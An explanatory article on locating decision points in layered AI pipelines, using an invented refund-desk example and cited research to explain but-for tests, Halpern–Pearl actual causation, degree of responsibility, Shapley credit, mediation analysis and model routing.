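# Where decisions are made in layered AI systems, and why the component that produces the output may not be the one that decided

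## What it means for one part of an AI system to decide

In a layered AI system, or pipeline, several components handle a case in turn before an output appears. A component may be a language model, a small classifier, a fixed rule, a search index, a software tool or a person. Researchers mostly call these pipelines compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes them as large language models joined to external parts such as retrievers, agents, tools and orchestrators. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of ways to tune these systems, notes that writers often use "compound AI system" interchangeably with "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program".

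Engineers build in layers largely to save money and time, and to add abilities or safeguards that a single model lacks. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes pipelines for object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning that came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of single large models while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. The trade-off is that the system's behaviour no longer depends on a single model. Control logic determines which component processes an input, what context that component receives and how the intermediate results combine.

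Each of these is a possible decision point, a place in the pipeline where more than one outcome was possible and something wholly or partly determined which one occurred. The person who receives the text or verdict usually deals only with the last component, the one that produced it, so it is natural to assume that the decision was made there.

### The component types

| Component | Takes in | Passes on |
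|---|---|---|
| Router | An incoming request | The same request, to one of several models |
| Safety classifier | A request or a draft answer | A risk score, which can trigger a block, a redirection or another safeguard |
| Retriever | A query | A few documents or passages, which join the model's input |
| Model | The request and whatever context earlier components supplied | Text, a label, a score or a verdict |
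| Gate | Another component's verdict, with material to check it against | The verdict unchanged, or a cancellation |
| Override | One or more values from the case | A fixed outcome if its condition holds; otherwise the verdict it received |
| Human reviewer | The case as the pipeline presents it | An approval, a correction or a signature |

Some components can settle a verdict without issuing one. A retriever does this when it leaves out the one relevant document, and a router does it when it picks a model that fails where another available model would have succeeded. Gravara and colleagues distinguish a router, which commits to a model before any model has answered, from a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if a scoring function rates the first answer too low. The threshold on that scoring function is therefore also a decision point.

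Gates and overrides are easy to confuse. A gate can only cancel another component's output, whereas an override can act without one and set the outcome regardless of the model's output.

### An invented example: the refund desk

Suppose an online shop handles refund claims with a pipeline and pays every claim unless something in the pipeline refuses it. A scorer first computes a fraud score between 0 and 1. A language model, the judge, then reads the claim, the score and the shop's returns policy. It may refuse the refund, but it must cite a clause of the policy if it does. A gate cancels the refusal if the cited clause does not support it. An override then refuses any claim with a fraud score of 0.9 or more. Finally, a second language model uses the verdict and the judge's notes to write the customer's letter.

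Write J for a refusal by the judge, G for the gate letting that refusal stand, and O for a score of 0.9 or more. The shop refuses exactly when

(J and G) or O

is true. The letter writer does not appear in the formula. Nor does the override's refusal ever pass through the gate, so nothing checks it against the policy.

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits a real research pipeline with a similar layout, which monitors Bitcoin transactions for money laundering. A language model judges each transaction, a gate downgrades a flag when the cited regulatory clauses do not support it, and a fixed rule flags any case in which a linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

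Suppose a customer asks for her money back on a kettle that arrived cracked. Her account is a week old, she had the parcel sent to a locker, and this is her third claim. The shop refused nineteen of the last twenty claims with that profile, and the scorer returns 0.93. The judge refuses the claim, citing the clause that limits returns to thirty days, but the customer wrote on day twelve, so the gate cancels the refusal. The override then refuses the claim because 0.93 exceeds 0.9, the threshold that the head of payments chose the previous spring after a run of losses. The customer gets a letter, drawn from the judge's notes, saying that she missed the thirty-day window.

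### Five meanings of "where the decision was made"

In the plainest sense, the component that decided is the one that produced the output. In the kettle example that is the letter writer, which had no influence on the verdict. People can be in the same position. In the finance workplaces covered by *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI systems, automated underwriting software generated loan approvals and denials, and employees communicated them to customers. For this reason, the study distinguishes agency, meaning whether a system's outputs suggest, decide or direct, from authority, meaning who issues the consequential decision.

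In a second sense, the component that decided is the one whose output made the difference. We can find it by imagining the system without each component. Without the judge, the override still refuses the kettle claim. Without the gate, the judge's bad refusal stands and the override refuses too. Without the override, the shop pays, so the override made the difference. The scorer, one step earlier, could also count, since a score of 0.4 would not have triggered the override. This sense can therefore have more than one right answer. It is also harder to apply when two components would each have refused on their own, as would have happened if the judge had cited a sound clause. Formal causal tests exist for such cases.

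Someone may instead be asking when an observer could first have predicted the outcome. Here that point is the claim form, from which an analyst who knew the shop's history could have forecast refusal at nineteen to one before any component ran. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents, which are models that act in several steps. Its method reveals the record of a run to the model piece by piece and tracks how likely the agent's final action becomes after each piece. It treats a large jump in likelihood as a sign that the piece drove the action. Such a jump is a good place to start looking, but information can make an outcome foreseeable without producing it, as the detail about the parcel locker does here.

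Prediction also leaves room for exceptions, and one claim in twenty of this kind was paid. The outcome became fixed slightly later, when the scorer returned 0.93. After that, the judge and the gate could not change the verdict as long as the software ran as designed, but they still ran and left a record that looked like deliberation.

An outcome can be settled well before the visible decision. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and modelled three ways of fitting it, unchanged, into the existing hiring process. In the lightest version, the tool only collects applications and filters on hard requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In the middle version, a selection meeting still takes place, but its members have no independent scores and start from the tool's ranking. In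 the fullest version, a ranking threshold replaces the meeting, and candidates below it drop out without anyone having looked at them. The hiring manager still interviews and makes a genuine choice, but only among candidates above the threshold. For the others, the outcome was settled several stages before the manager's decision.

In the last meaning, the decider is whoever set the rule or threshold, which for the kettle is the head of payments. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) gave the classic account of how this kind of decision moves from officials to system designers in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Officials at the Dutch office for student grants once had enormous leeway. A department head might see an applicant arrive by car and conclude that he could pay for his own studies, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. As computers took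 over the work from the mid-1960s, the agency had to formalise its assessments, and many choices moved from the official handling the file to the people who designed the software. Decisions became much less arbitrary, but there was no longer an official who could make an exception. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that the only way to soften a system-level rule is to redesign the system. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), which proposes a framework for dividing analytic work between people and AI, holds that calibrating a threshold encodes a judgement about risk, so the institution should do it.

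For the refused kettle claim, the five answers are the letter writer, the override, the claim form, the fraud score and the head of payments. All five are correct, because each is the answer to a different question. People who haven't noticed this can argue for a long time about "who decided".

The answers also vary from claim to claim within the same pipeline. If the customer has a score of 0.2 and makes the claim on day forty, the judge's refusal makes the difference, the outcome stays open until the gate lets that refusal stand, and whoever wrote the thirty-day clause set the relevant rule. A general statement such as "the model makes the refund decisions" can therefore be true of most claims but false of the disputed one.

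### Three ways of being hidden

A decision point is hidden if the output, the log or the public documentation does not reveal it. It can be hidden in one of these ways without being hidden in the others.

The kettle letter is an example of absence from the output, since the customer reads about a time limit and nothing about a fraud score. Brännström and colleagues found a milder case in the recruitment tool. Automated scoring handles most candidates, and human evaluators score a minority. The system documentation describes the criterion for this routing, but the recruiter's results don't show which path a candidate took. Two equal totals can therefore mean different things, because human evaluators let earlier answers affect how they read later ones, while the automated scoring treats each answer independently.

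A decision can be missing from the log because the trace, the record of what each component received and returned on one case, is incomplete. If the refund desk stored only final verdicts and letters, an investigator could not tell from the records whether the override had fired. In the pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited, the software stored the gate's result, but only when the gate fired. When the result was missing, they had to work out each component's responsibility for every value it could have had, and report a range. Records of human decisions can also have gaps. Before the municipality had introduced any AI, its HR managers could not reconstruct from the records how a hiring decision had been reached, because staff took only informal notes of their meetings.

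The third kind is absence from public documentation. The credit agency SCHUFA supplies German lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. In the dispute behind *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. The public could therefore know that the score existed but could not inspect how SCHUFA calculated it.

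The refund desk could log every use of the override and publish nothing. It could also publish the 0.9 rule on its website and still send this customer a letter about thirty days. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) warns that embedding algorithms in government may move discretion into less visible spaces and so reduce accountability. It helps to specify what is hidden in each case, because a published rule does not replace a missing log entry.

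### What depends on the answer

To fix the system, a manager who reads the kettle letter will probably rewrite the judge's instructions about the thirty-day window. The judge did make a mistake, but the gate had already caught it, and the next claim with a score of 0.93 will fail in the same way. *SETA* (2026), which presents a statistical method for tracing faults through compound systems, cautions that blaming the first component to fail can mislead. In longer chains, it may be impossible to assign blame from outcomes alone. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a system of eight agents that run in sequence to help people write prompts, and acknowledges that no user-facing measure of success can be traced to any one agent. The system's logs provided component-level evidence for three of the eight.

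The same difficulty affects test scores, which people usually read as facts about a model. Models are tested inside a harness, or scaffold, which is software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and determines when to retry or stop. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, had each scored 97.5, but a script containing no language model scored 96.8. The harness was handling the retries, paging, removal of duplicates and submission, which the benchmark was meant to test.

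The scoring was also flawed because it graded the form of a submission, so invented records scored the same as correct ones. When the researchers gave those choices to the models and checked the results against the true records, the scores of eight models spread out from 0.974 to 0.000. Neither change was enough on its own. The zeros should be interpreted with care, because for the weakest models they reflect both poor choices and a failure to copy the records.

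Harnesses can matter even where the model contributes substantially to the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in another. That 9.5-point gap is enough to reorder a ranking, since six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. However, this is one model on one leaderboard, and the source is a position paper.

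The choice among the five meanings has legal consequences when responsibility is at issue. SCHUFA argued that it merely sent information to its contractual partners, who made the actual decisions. That is correct on the first meaning, because the lender issued the refusal. Yet the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation whenever the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning was partly practical. If only the lender counted as deciding, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not supply one because it generally does not have the information.

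The judgment places the legal decision with the earlier component that mostly determined the answer, rather than the one that issued it. But it relies on how lenders generally behave, and "strongly" is a matter of degree. It offers no test for a single case in which a bank officer did read the file and would have refused anyway. Having a person at the end of the chain does not settle which component decided either, because, as *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* observes, a human reviewer may end up legitimising a system's output instead of correcting it.

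## Causal tests for finding the deciding component

To find out which component made the difference to an outcome, an investigator can rerun the case with one component's output changed and everything else the same. Philosophers and computer scientists developed tests like this for events in general, such as forest fires and elections. The tests suit AI pipelines unusually well because software can run the same case twice.

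The refund desk refuses a claim when the judge refuses it and the gate lets that refusal stand (J and G), or when the override fires (O).

### The but-for test

A component is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would have been different without that component's actual output, all else held fixed. Lawyers use the same test. In a pipeline, the next component still has to receive something, so the removed output needs a stand-in. Chaughule and colleagues, who audited the Bitcoin pipeline, call this stand-in a null policy and require it to be a value that the rest of the pipeline can accept. At the refund desk, the null policies are that the judge abstains (J = 0), the gate lets every refusal through (G = 1), and the override never fires (O = 0).

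Let Y be 1 if the shop refuses the claim and 0 if it pays. Component i is a but-for cause when

Y(all actual outputs) ≠ Y(component i at its null, the others at their actual outputs)

In the kettle claim, the judge refused, the gate rejected the refusal, and the override fired, so J = 1, G = 0 and O = 1.

| Component switched off | (J and G) or O | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 and 0) or 1 | Refused |
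| Judge | (0 and 0) or 1 | Refused |
| Gate | (1 and 1) or 1 | Refused |
| Override | (1 and 0) or 0 | Paid |

Only the override is a but-for cause of the refusal.

Suppose the customer had written on day forty instead of day twelve. The thirty-day clause then supports the judge's refusal, the gate lets it stand, and all three values are 1. The override would still refuse the claim if the judge were removed, and the judge's refusal would stand if the override were removed. No single component is a but-for cause, so an investigator who relied on this test alone would have to report that no component caused the refusal.

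The test also fails when one component acts before another that would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the engineers save computing time by skipping the override after the gate lets a refusal stand. On day forty the judge refuses, the gate lets the refusal stand and the override never runs. The judge's refusal clearly produced the outcome, but without it the override would have run and refused. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy had not thrown hers.

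### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, kept the counterfactual idea but allowed the investigator to apply it under a contingency, meaning a version of the case in which some other variables have also changed. They describe a case by a set of variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. In their definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if these conditions hold:

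- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2(a).** For some other value x′ of X, and some setting w′ of a group of other variables W, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC2(b).** With X back at x, the outcome still happens when any subset of W takes its values from w′, even if any of the remaining variables stay at their actual values.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. This stops "the judge refused and the clock struck four" from counting as a cause.

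For the day-forty claim in the original pipeline, the outcome depends on the judge under the contingency that the override is off, which satisfies AC2(a). With the judge's refusal restored, the shop refuses whether the override is on or off, which satisfies AC2(b). The judge is therefore an actual cause. The override is also an actual cause, by the same argument with the judge abstaining.

The kettle claim shows why AC2(b) is so strict. The judge's bad refusal would have mattered if the override had been off and the gate had passed it. Those two changes together satisfy AC2(a). But AC2(b) requires that the claim still be refused if only one of them is made. With the override off and the gate at its actual value, the shop pays, so the judge is not a cause. The earlier 2001 version of the definition did not test the subsets of W and would have counted the judge as a cause. Hopkins and Pearl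 showed the mistake with a case of the same form. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. A did not cause the death, just as the judge did not cause the kettle refusal.

Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler. The investigator may no longer imagine changes in other variables and may only freeze some of them at the values they actually had:

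with X changed to x′ and W at its actual values, the outcome does not happen

This replaces AC2(a) and makes AC2(b) unnecessary. It gives the same answers for the kettle claim. For the pipeline that skips the override, the investigator holds the override fixed as not firing and removes the judge's refusal. The shop then pays, so the judge is a cause, as common sense suggests.

The two versions disagree about the original day-forty claim. When variables are frozen under Halpern's version, changing either the judge's refusal or the override leaves the other in place, so neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. Halpern considers it an advantage that his version distinguishes outcomes that either event could have produced from outcomes that needed both. But an auditor who wants to name the judge and the override separately has to use the weaker phrase "part of a cause" for each.

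Nobody has shown that either version is correct. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is "right", only that it is useful. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes dozens of attempts to improve on the Halpern–Pearl definitions. He derives twelve formal definitions, one equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, and recommends a rival.

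For an auditor, the choice of model probably matters more than the choice between these definitions. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that every causal claim is relative to a model and that the modeller's choice of variables is partly subjective. The formula (J and G) or O describes both the pipeline that skips the override and the one that always runs it, because the two refuse exactly the same claims. An investigator with only the formula would treat the judge and the override as equals on day forty, while one who also knew the running order would identify the judge as the deciding component. A trace therefore needs to record which components ran and in what order, as well as their outputs.

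### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation gives a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned it into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the component. A but-for cause has k = 0 and responsibility 1, and something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that vote became critical. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has responsibility 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), this measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

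The override has responsibility 1 for the kettle refusal. The judge has 0, and so does the gate, because cancelling a refusal cannot help cause one. On day forty, the judge, the override and the gate each have responsibility 1/2. The gate is included because it could have cancelled the refusal and did not. Comparing the gate only with its null policy would miss this, because a gate that is off also lets refusals through. The definition of actual causation allows a comparison with any alternative output, including cancelling the refusal.

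The components' responsibility values can add up to more than 1. On day forty, three components have 1/2 each. If the shop closed a customer's account only when a refusal stood and the override also fired, the judge, the gate and the override would each have responsibility 1 for the closure.

The number isn't always available either. If the log for a high-scoring claim recorded the judge's refusal but not what the gate did with it, the judge's responsibility could be 0 or 1/2, and the override's could be 1 or 1/2. Chaughule and colleagues reported such a range where their trace was incomplete, which is more honest than guessing.

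Engineers can also use the measure to assess fault tolerance. Chockler and Halpern note that if a component has responsibility 1, its failure alone would change the outcome, so a fault-tolerant system should have no component with a high degree of responsibility.

### Shapley credit and the choice of null policy

The degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest sufficient change, not on how many such changes there are. Two pairs of components could have prevented the refusal of the day-forty claim: the judge with the override, or the gate with the override. All three components have responsibility 1/2, although the override belongs to both pairs and the judge and gate belong to only one each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) illustrates this limitation with a three-player example that has the same structure.

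Shapley credit takes every combination into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a pipeline with n components, let v(S) be the probability of the outcome when the components in a set S run and all the others are at their nulls. It is a probability because a language model may answer differently when it runs again. The credit of component i is

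φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. This is the same as switching the components on one at a time, noting how much each changes the probability of refusal when it comes on, and averaging over all possible orders. With three components there are six orders. For the kettle claim, with the null policies given earlier, they work out as follows.

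| Order of switching on | Judge | Gate | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, gate, override | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Judge, override, gate | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate, judge, override | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Gate, override, judge | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Override, judge, gate | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Override, gate, judge | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Average** | **1/3** | **−1/6** | **5/6** |

The credits add up to 1, which is the difference between the full pipeline (refused) and the pipeline with everything off (paid). The gate's credit is negative because it works against refusal. The judge gets a third of the credit even though it has no responsibility for what happened, because in two of the six orders its bad refusal takes effect before the gate is turned on.

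These tests all depend on the null policies. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. The paper is about the inputs of a single model, but the point applies equally to components.

The shop could reasonably have chosen other nulls. If it forbids any refusal that nobody has checked, switching off the gate means cancelling every refusal. If it refuses any claim that nobody has read, switching off the judge means refusing the claim. These nulls change the credits for the kettle claim, even though its trace stays the same.

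| Judge when off | Gate when off | Judge's credit | Gate's credit | Override's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Passes refusals | 1/3 | −1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Abstains | Cancels refusals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | Passes refusals | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The total in the last row is 0 because the shop would have refused the claim even with every component off. An analyst who chose the null policies after seeing the credits could give the override anywhere from half the credit to all of it. Chaughule and colleagues therefore fix the null policies in advance and treat them as part of the causal claim.

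To measure interventional credit, the investigator sets a component's output and leaves the other components alone. Outcomes from past claims in which the judge did not refuse are not a reliable substitute. If the judge tends to refuse when the fraud score is high, most of those claims will have low scores, and the override will not have acted on them either. The judge will then seem responsible for the override's effect.

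Janzing and colleagues demonstrate the error with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the lookup method gives the ignored input a credit of 1/4. Setting the inputs directly gives it 0, which is correct.

Shapley credits also depend on which version of the formula is used. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes an asymmetric version that counts only the orders that follow the causal sequence. The refund desk's gate can act only on something the judge has done, so this version would drop the three orders in which the gate comes on before the judge. The credits for the kettle claim would then be 2/3 for the judge, −1/3 for the gate and 2/3 for the override. This gives the judge as much credit as the override, which caused the refusal. A published Shapley figure therefore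 means little unless it comes with the null policies and the version of the formula used.

### One score, two paths

None of these tests shows whether a component's output reflects its own assessment or a signal from upstream. At the refund desk, the fraud score can lead to a refusal through the override or through the judge, whose instructions include the score. Mediation analysis separates such paths. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the definitions that Chaughule and colleagues adapted to pipelines.

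Suppose that the gate passes everything. The judge refuses with probability 0.2 when it sees a low score and 0.8 when it sees a high one. The override fires only on a high score. Because the investigator controls the software, the judge and the override can receive different scores for the same claim. The probability of refusal is then:

| | Override receives low score | Override receives high score |
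|---|---|---|
| **Judge receives low score** | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Judge receives high score** | 0.8 | 1 |

The natural direct effect is the change when only the override's score rises. The natural indirect effect is the change when only the judge's score rises. The total effect is the change when both rise.

direct effect = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

indirect effect = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

total effect = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

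The direct and indirect effects add up to 1.4, well above the total effect. Out of ten such claims, the judge would refuse two on a low score, and those two plus six more on a high score. The override would refuse all ten when it fires, which adds eight refusals to the first two. Those eight include the six that the high score would have added, so summing the effects counts those six twice.

Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. To find the reverse indirect effect here, we start with both components receiving the high score and lower only the judge's. The override still refuses everything, so the reverse indirect effect is 0 and the total effect is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. In a linear system, raising and lowering a value have equal and opposite effects, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The refund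 desk is not linear, because once one component has refused a claim, a second refusal changes nothing.

*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) shows that the total can be split into parts that do add up, but there are two ways to split it. If the override's score rises first, the direct part is 0.8 and the indirect part is 0. If the judge's score rises first, the direct part is 0.2 and the indirect part is 0.6. So either none or three quarters of the score's influence passes through the judge, depending on the order. Chaughule and colleagues avoid this arbitrary choice by reporting the direct, indirect and total effects separately.

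The indirect effect of 0.6 measures how closely the judge follows the score, not how much the shop's decisions depend on the judge. To find out whether showing the judge a lower score would rescue any high-scoring claims, the head of payments would need the reverse indirect effect, which is 0.

Outside software, these quantities are hard to measure. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, a researcher would have to give each patient the drug along with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so medical researchers need further assumptions. Testing a pipeline doesn't require those assumptions, because its operator can feed one score to the judge and another to the rule.

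### Decision-source attribution

Chaughule and colleagues combine these tests in a protocol called decision-source attribution, which has three layers. The first applies the 2005 definition of actual causation and the degree of responsibility to a single case. The second calculates interventional Shapley credit and averages it over groups of cases. The third measures the direct, indirect and total effects of an upstream signal.

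An investigator begins by naming the event to explain, because a component can cause one event and not another. In the kettle case, the judge caused the letter to give the thirty-day limit as the reason for the refusal, but did not cause the refusal itself. The investigator then fixes the null policies, runs the evidence-gathering stages once per case, and freezes the result so that every later run uses the same material. Components with random outputs are run several times. Three components have eight on/off combinations and four have sixteen, so the protocol can try them all, but twenty components would have more than a million.

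Chaughule and colleagues report credit by group instead of relying on an overall average. At the refund desk, a judge might catch fraud among high-value claims but cause false refusals among low-value ones, and the average could make the judge look harmless. They also check the calculations against cases with known answers, including the 11–0 election, and confirm that a variable that nothing reads gets a responsibility of 0.

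Freezing the evidence makes the runs comparable, but the test then misses any influence on how the evidence was collected. If an earlier component had access to the fraud score while choosing which documents to collect, the documents may reflect the score. Hiding the score from the judge would not remove that influence, and the protocol would credit the judge for a decision that the choice of documents had already biased.

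**Ablation can miss the deciding component.** Engineers often assess a component by ablation, which means removing it and measuring how the system's accuracy changes. Suppose that without its gate, the refund desk refuses ten more claims, five wrongly and five rightly. Accuracy stays the same, so the gate appears to do nothing, although it decided those ten claims. On a set of day-forty claims with high scores, removing either the judge or the override alone would change nothing, so both would look useless.

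An ablation also cannot distinguish a judge that independently agrees with the override from one that copies the score the override uses, because removing either judge leaves the same refusals in place. The mediation test can, because only the copying judge changes its verdict when the investigator alters the score and keeps the other evidence fixed. Engineers usually run ablations to decide whether a component is worth keeping, and ablation is still the right method for that.

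The design of a test settles some attribution results before anyone collects data. The letter writer will always have zero credit for refusals. With the original null policies, the gate's credit for a refusal can never be positive, and the override's credit will be exactly zero on any claim with a score below 0.9. If the judge never refuses any claim in a test set, the override must receive all the credit. An auditor who presented that last result as a discovery about the override would only be reporting that the judge refused nothing, perhaps because of a fault. This happened in Chaughule and colleagues' first runs, where a prompt cut short had left the judge inactive on the hardest cases, and they did not count the override's full credit as a finding.

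They prove several such results so that readers can set them aside. One applies to any outcome that requires both a supported flag from the judge and a rule that fires, as the account closures described earlier do. Neither can cause the outcome without the other, so they must receive equal credit whatever the data. Another concerns mediation in the pipeline they audited. The rule that flags a transaction there uses wallet scores, not the transaction score, so the transaction score's direct effect on the flag is zero by construction.

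Measurement is informative when more than one result is possible. This happens when components behave randomly, when a component can push the decision in either direction, when components' effects depend on each other, or when a signal travels by several paths.

### When actual causation and Shapley credit disagree

Chaughule and colleagues tried the protocol on a case of this kind by altering the override in their Bitcoin pipeline. The original override could only raise a flag. The two-sided version could also clear a flag that had passed the gate, if every linked wallet scored below 0.50. They applied it to stored outputs from Llama and Qwen, two language models that had served as the judge.

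The new power to clear flags changed the outcome of only one case with Llama, where it lowered the probability of a flag from 0.20 to 0, and of none with Qwen. Yet it received a Shapley credit of −1/6 in eight combinations of case and model where the gate had already rejected every flag. Its responsibility under actual causation was 0 in those same combinations.

The same disagreement can arise at the refund desk. Suppose that the override also pays any claim with a score below 0.1, even if the gate has let a refusal through. A customer has a score of 0.05, and the judge refuses her claim on an irrelevant clause. The gate cancels the refusal, so the shop pays. The low-score rule made no difference and has no responsibility for the payment. But Shapley credit also covers combinations in which the gate is off, where the judge's refusal gets through and the low-score rule reverses it. The credits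 for refusal are 1/3 for the judge and −1/6 each for the gate and the override.

The backup rule can also lower the gate's responsibility for the payment. Without the rule, the gate would be a but-for cause, with responsibility 1. Because the rule would have made the shop pay anyway, Chaughule and colleagues' method reduces the gate's responsibility to 1/2. That figure depends on which facts the investigator may freeze. In the rock-throwing case, Chockler and Halpern give Suzy responsibility 1 if the investigator may freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and 1/2 if that is too unrealistic to consider. By the same reasoning, the gate would keep its responsibility of 1 if the investigator could freeze the fact that the backup rule did not act.

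Someone reviewing this payment, such as an auditor or the customer's lawyer, needs actual causation. The gate cancelled the refusal, so a report that gave the low-score rule equal credit would describe something that never happened. An engineer considering removing the gate needs to know about the low-score rule, because it would catch some of the same mistakes. The rule's Shapley credit reflects this backup role, but it is an average over all combinations, so the engineer should also look up v(S) for the pipeline without the gate.

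The experiment shows that the two measures can disagree on real model outputs, but it does not show how often they would disagree in practice. Nobody deployed the two-sided rule. The researchers first set the lower threshold at 0.10. Before calculating any credit, they raised it to 0.50 because a threshold of 0.10 could not have affected any case that the judge flagged.

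## Routers and fallbacks between models

A router's choice of model can cause a wrong answer that another model would not have given, even though the answer looks like the work of one model. A fallback happens later, when a second model takes over a request that a safety classifier has blocked or the first model has failed to handle. Either way, the user may be reading text from a model they did not choose.

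### How a router picks a model

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for a mix of models, some running on a company's own machines and others rented from outside providers. The router turns each request into a set of signals, checks them against rules, and picks a model from the list attached to the winning rule.

The router can check thirteen kinds of signal. Keywords, length, language and the user's access rights take less than a millisecond to check. Subject, difficulty, personal data and attempts to manipulate the model need small neural classifiers, which take roughly 10 to 120 milliseconds. Each check returns a yes or no and a confidence between 0 and 1. To save time, the router computes only the signals that active rules use.

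Difficulty shows how much a signal can depend on its designers. Engineers supply sample questions that they consider hard and others that they consider easy. The software converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares the new request with the samples:

difficulty = highest similarity to a hard sample − highest similarity to an easy sample

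With a threshold of 0.1, a request that scores 0.62 against the nearest hard sample and 0.48 against the nearest easy one has a difficulty of 0.14 and counts as hard. The router measures only which samples the request resembles, before any model works on the problem, so a simple question in technical language can count as hard.

Thresholds also differ between deployments. Liu and colleagues give the example of a manipulation detector that fires at a score of 0.65 on a public chatbot and at 0.9 on an internal tool, where false alarms are more of a nuisance. The same message, scored 0.8 by the same classifier, would trigger the safeguard only on the chatbot.

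The rules combine signals with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule has a priority and its own list of candidate models. When several rules match, the router normally follows the one with the highest priority and breaks ties by the order in which the rules were entered. It can instead follow the rule with the highest average confidence, an option Liu and colleagues recommend for experiments.

Suppose the online shop from the refund example adds a chat assistant with two routing rules. The legal rule, which has higher priority, sends a message to a large model if the message's similarity to a set of sample legal questions is at least 0.75. The delivery rule sends any message containing the word "parcel" to a small, cheap model. A customer writes, "My parcel arrived broken. What are my rights?" Her message scores 0.78 on legal similarity, and the keyword match has a confidence of 1.

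| Setting | Rules that match | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.75, highest priority wins | Legal and delivery | Large |
| Threshold 0.75, highest confidence wins | Legal and delivery | Small |
| Threshold 0.80, highest priority wins | Delivery | Small |

If the small model then misstates her rights, the shop's engineers could blame the model, the threshold or the way the router resolves conflicts between rules, because changing any of them might have prevented the mistake. To find out whether the routing mattered, they would have to send the same message to the large model and compare the answers. The customer can't run that test unless the shop lets her choose a model.

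Once a rule is chosen, a selection algorithm picks one of that rule's candidate models. Some of the available algorithms take current response times into account, so two identical messages could reach different models because one server was busy. A rule can also return a stored answer to a similar earlier question, in which case no model runs. A trace that records only the request and the name of the chosen rule would not show that either had happened.

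### Why most redirected requests can be harmless

A safety classifier that redirects requests is a router that decides only whether a request is risky. If risky requests are rare, most of the requests it redirects will be harmless, even if the classifier is accurate.

Suppose that 1% of requests are risky. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of benign requests. For 10,000 requests:

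| | Redirected | Not redirected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

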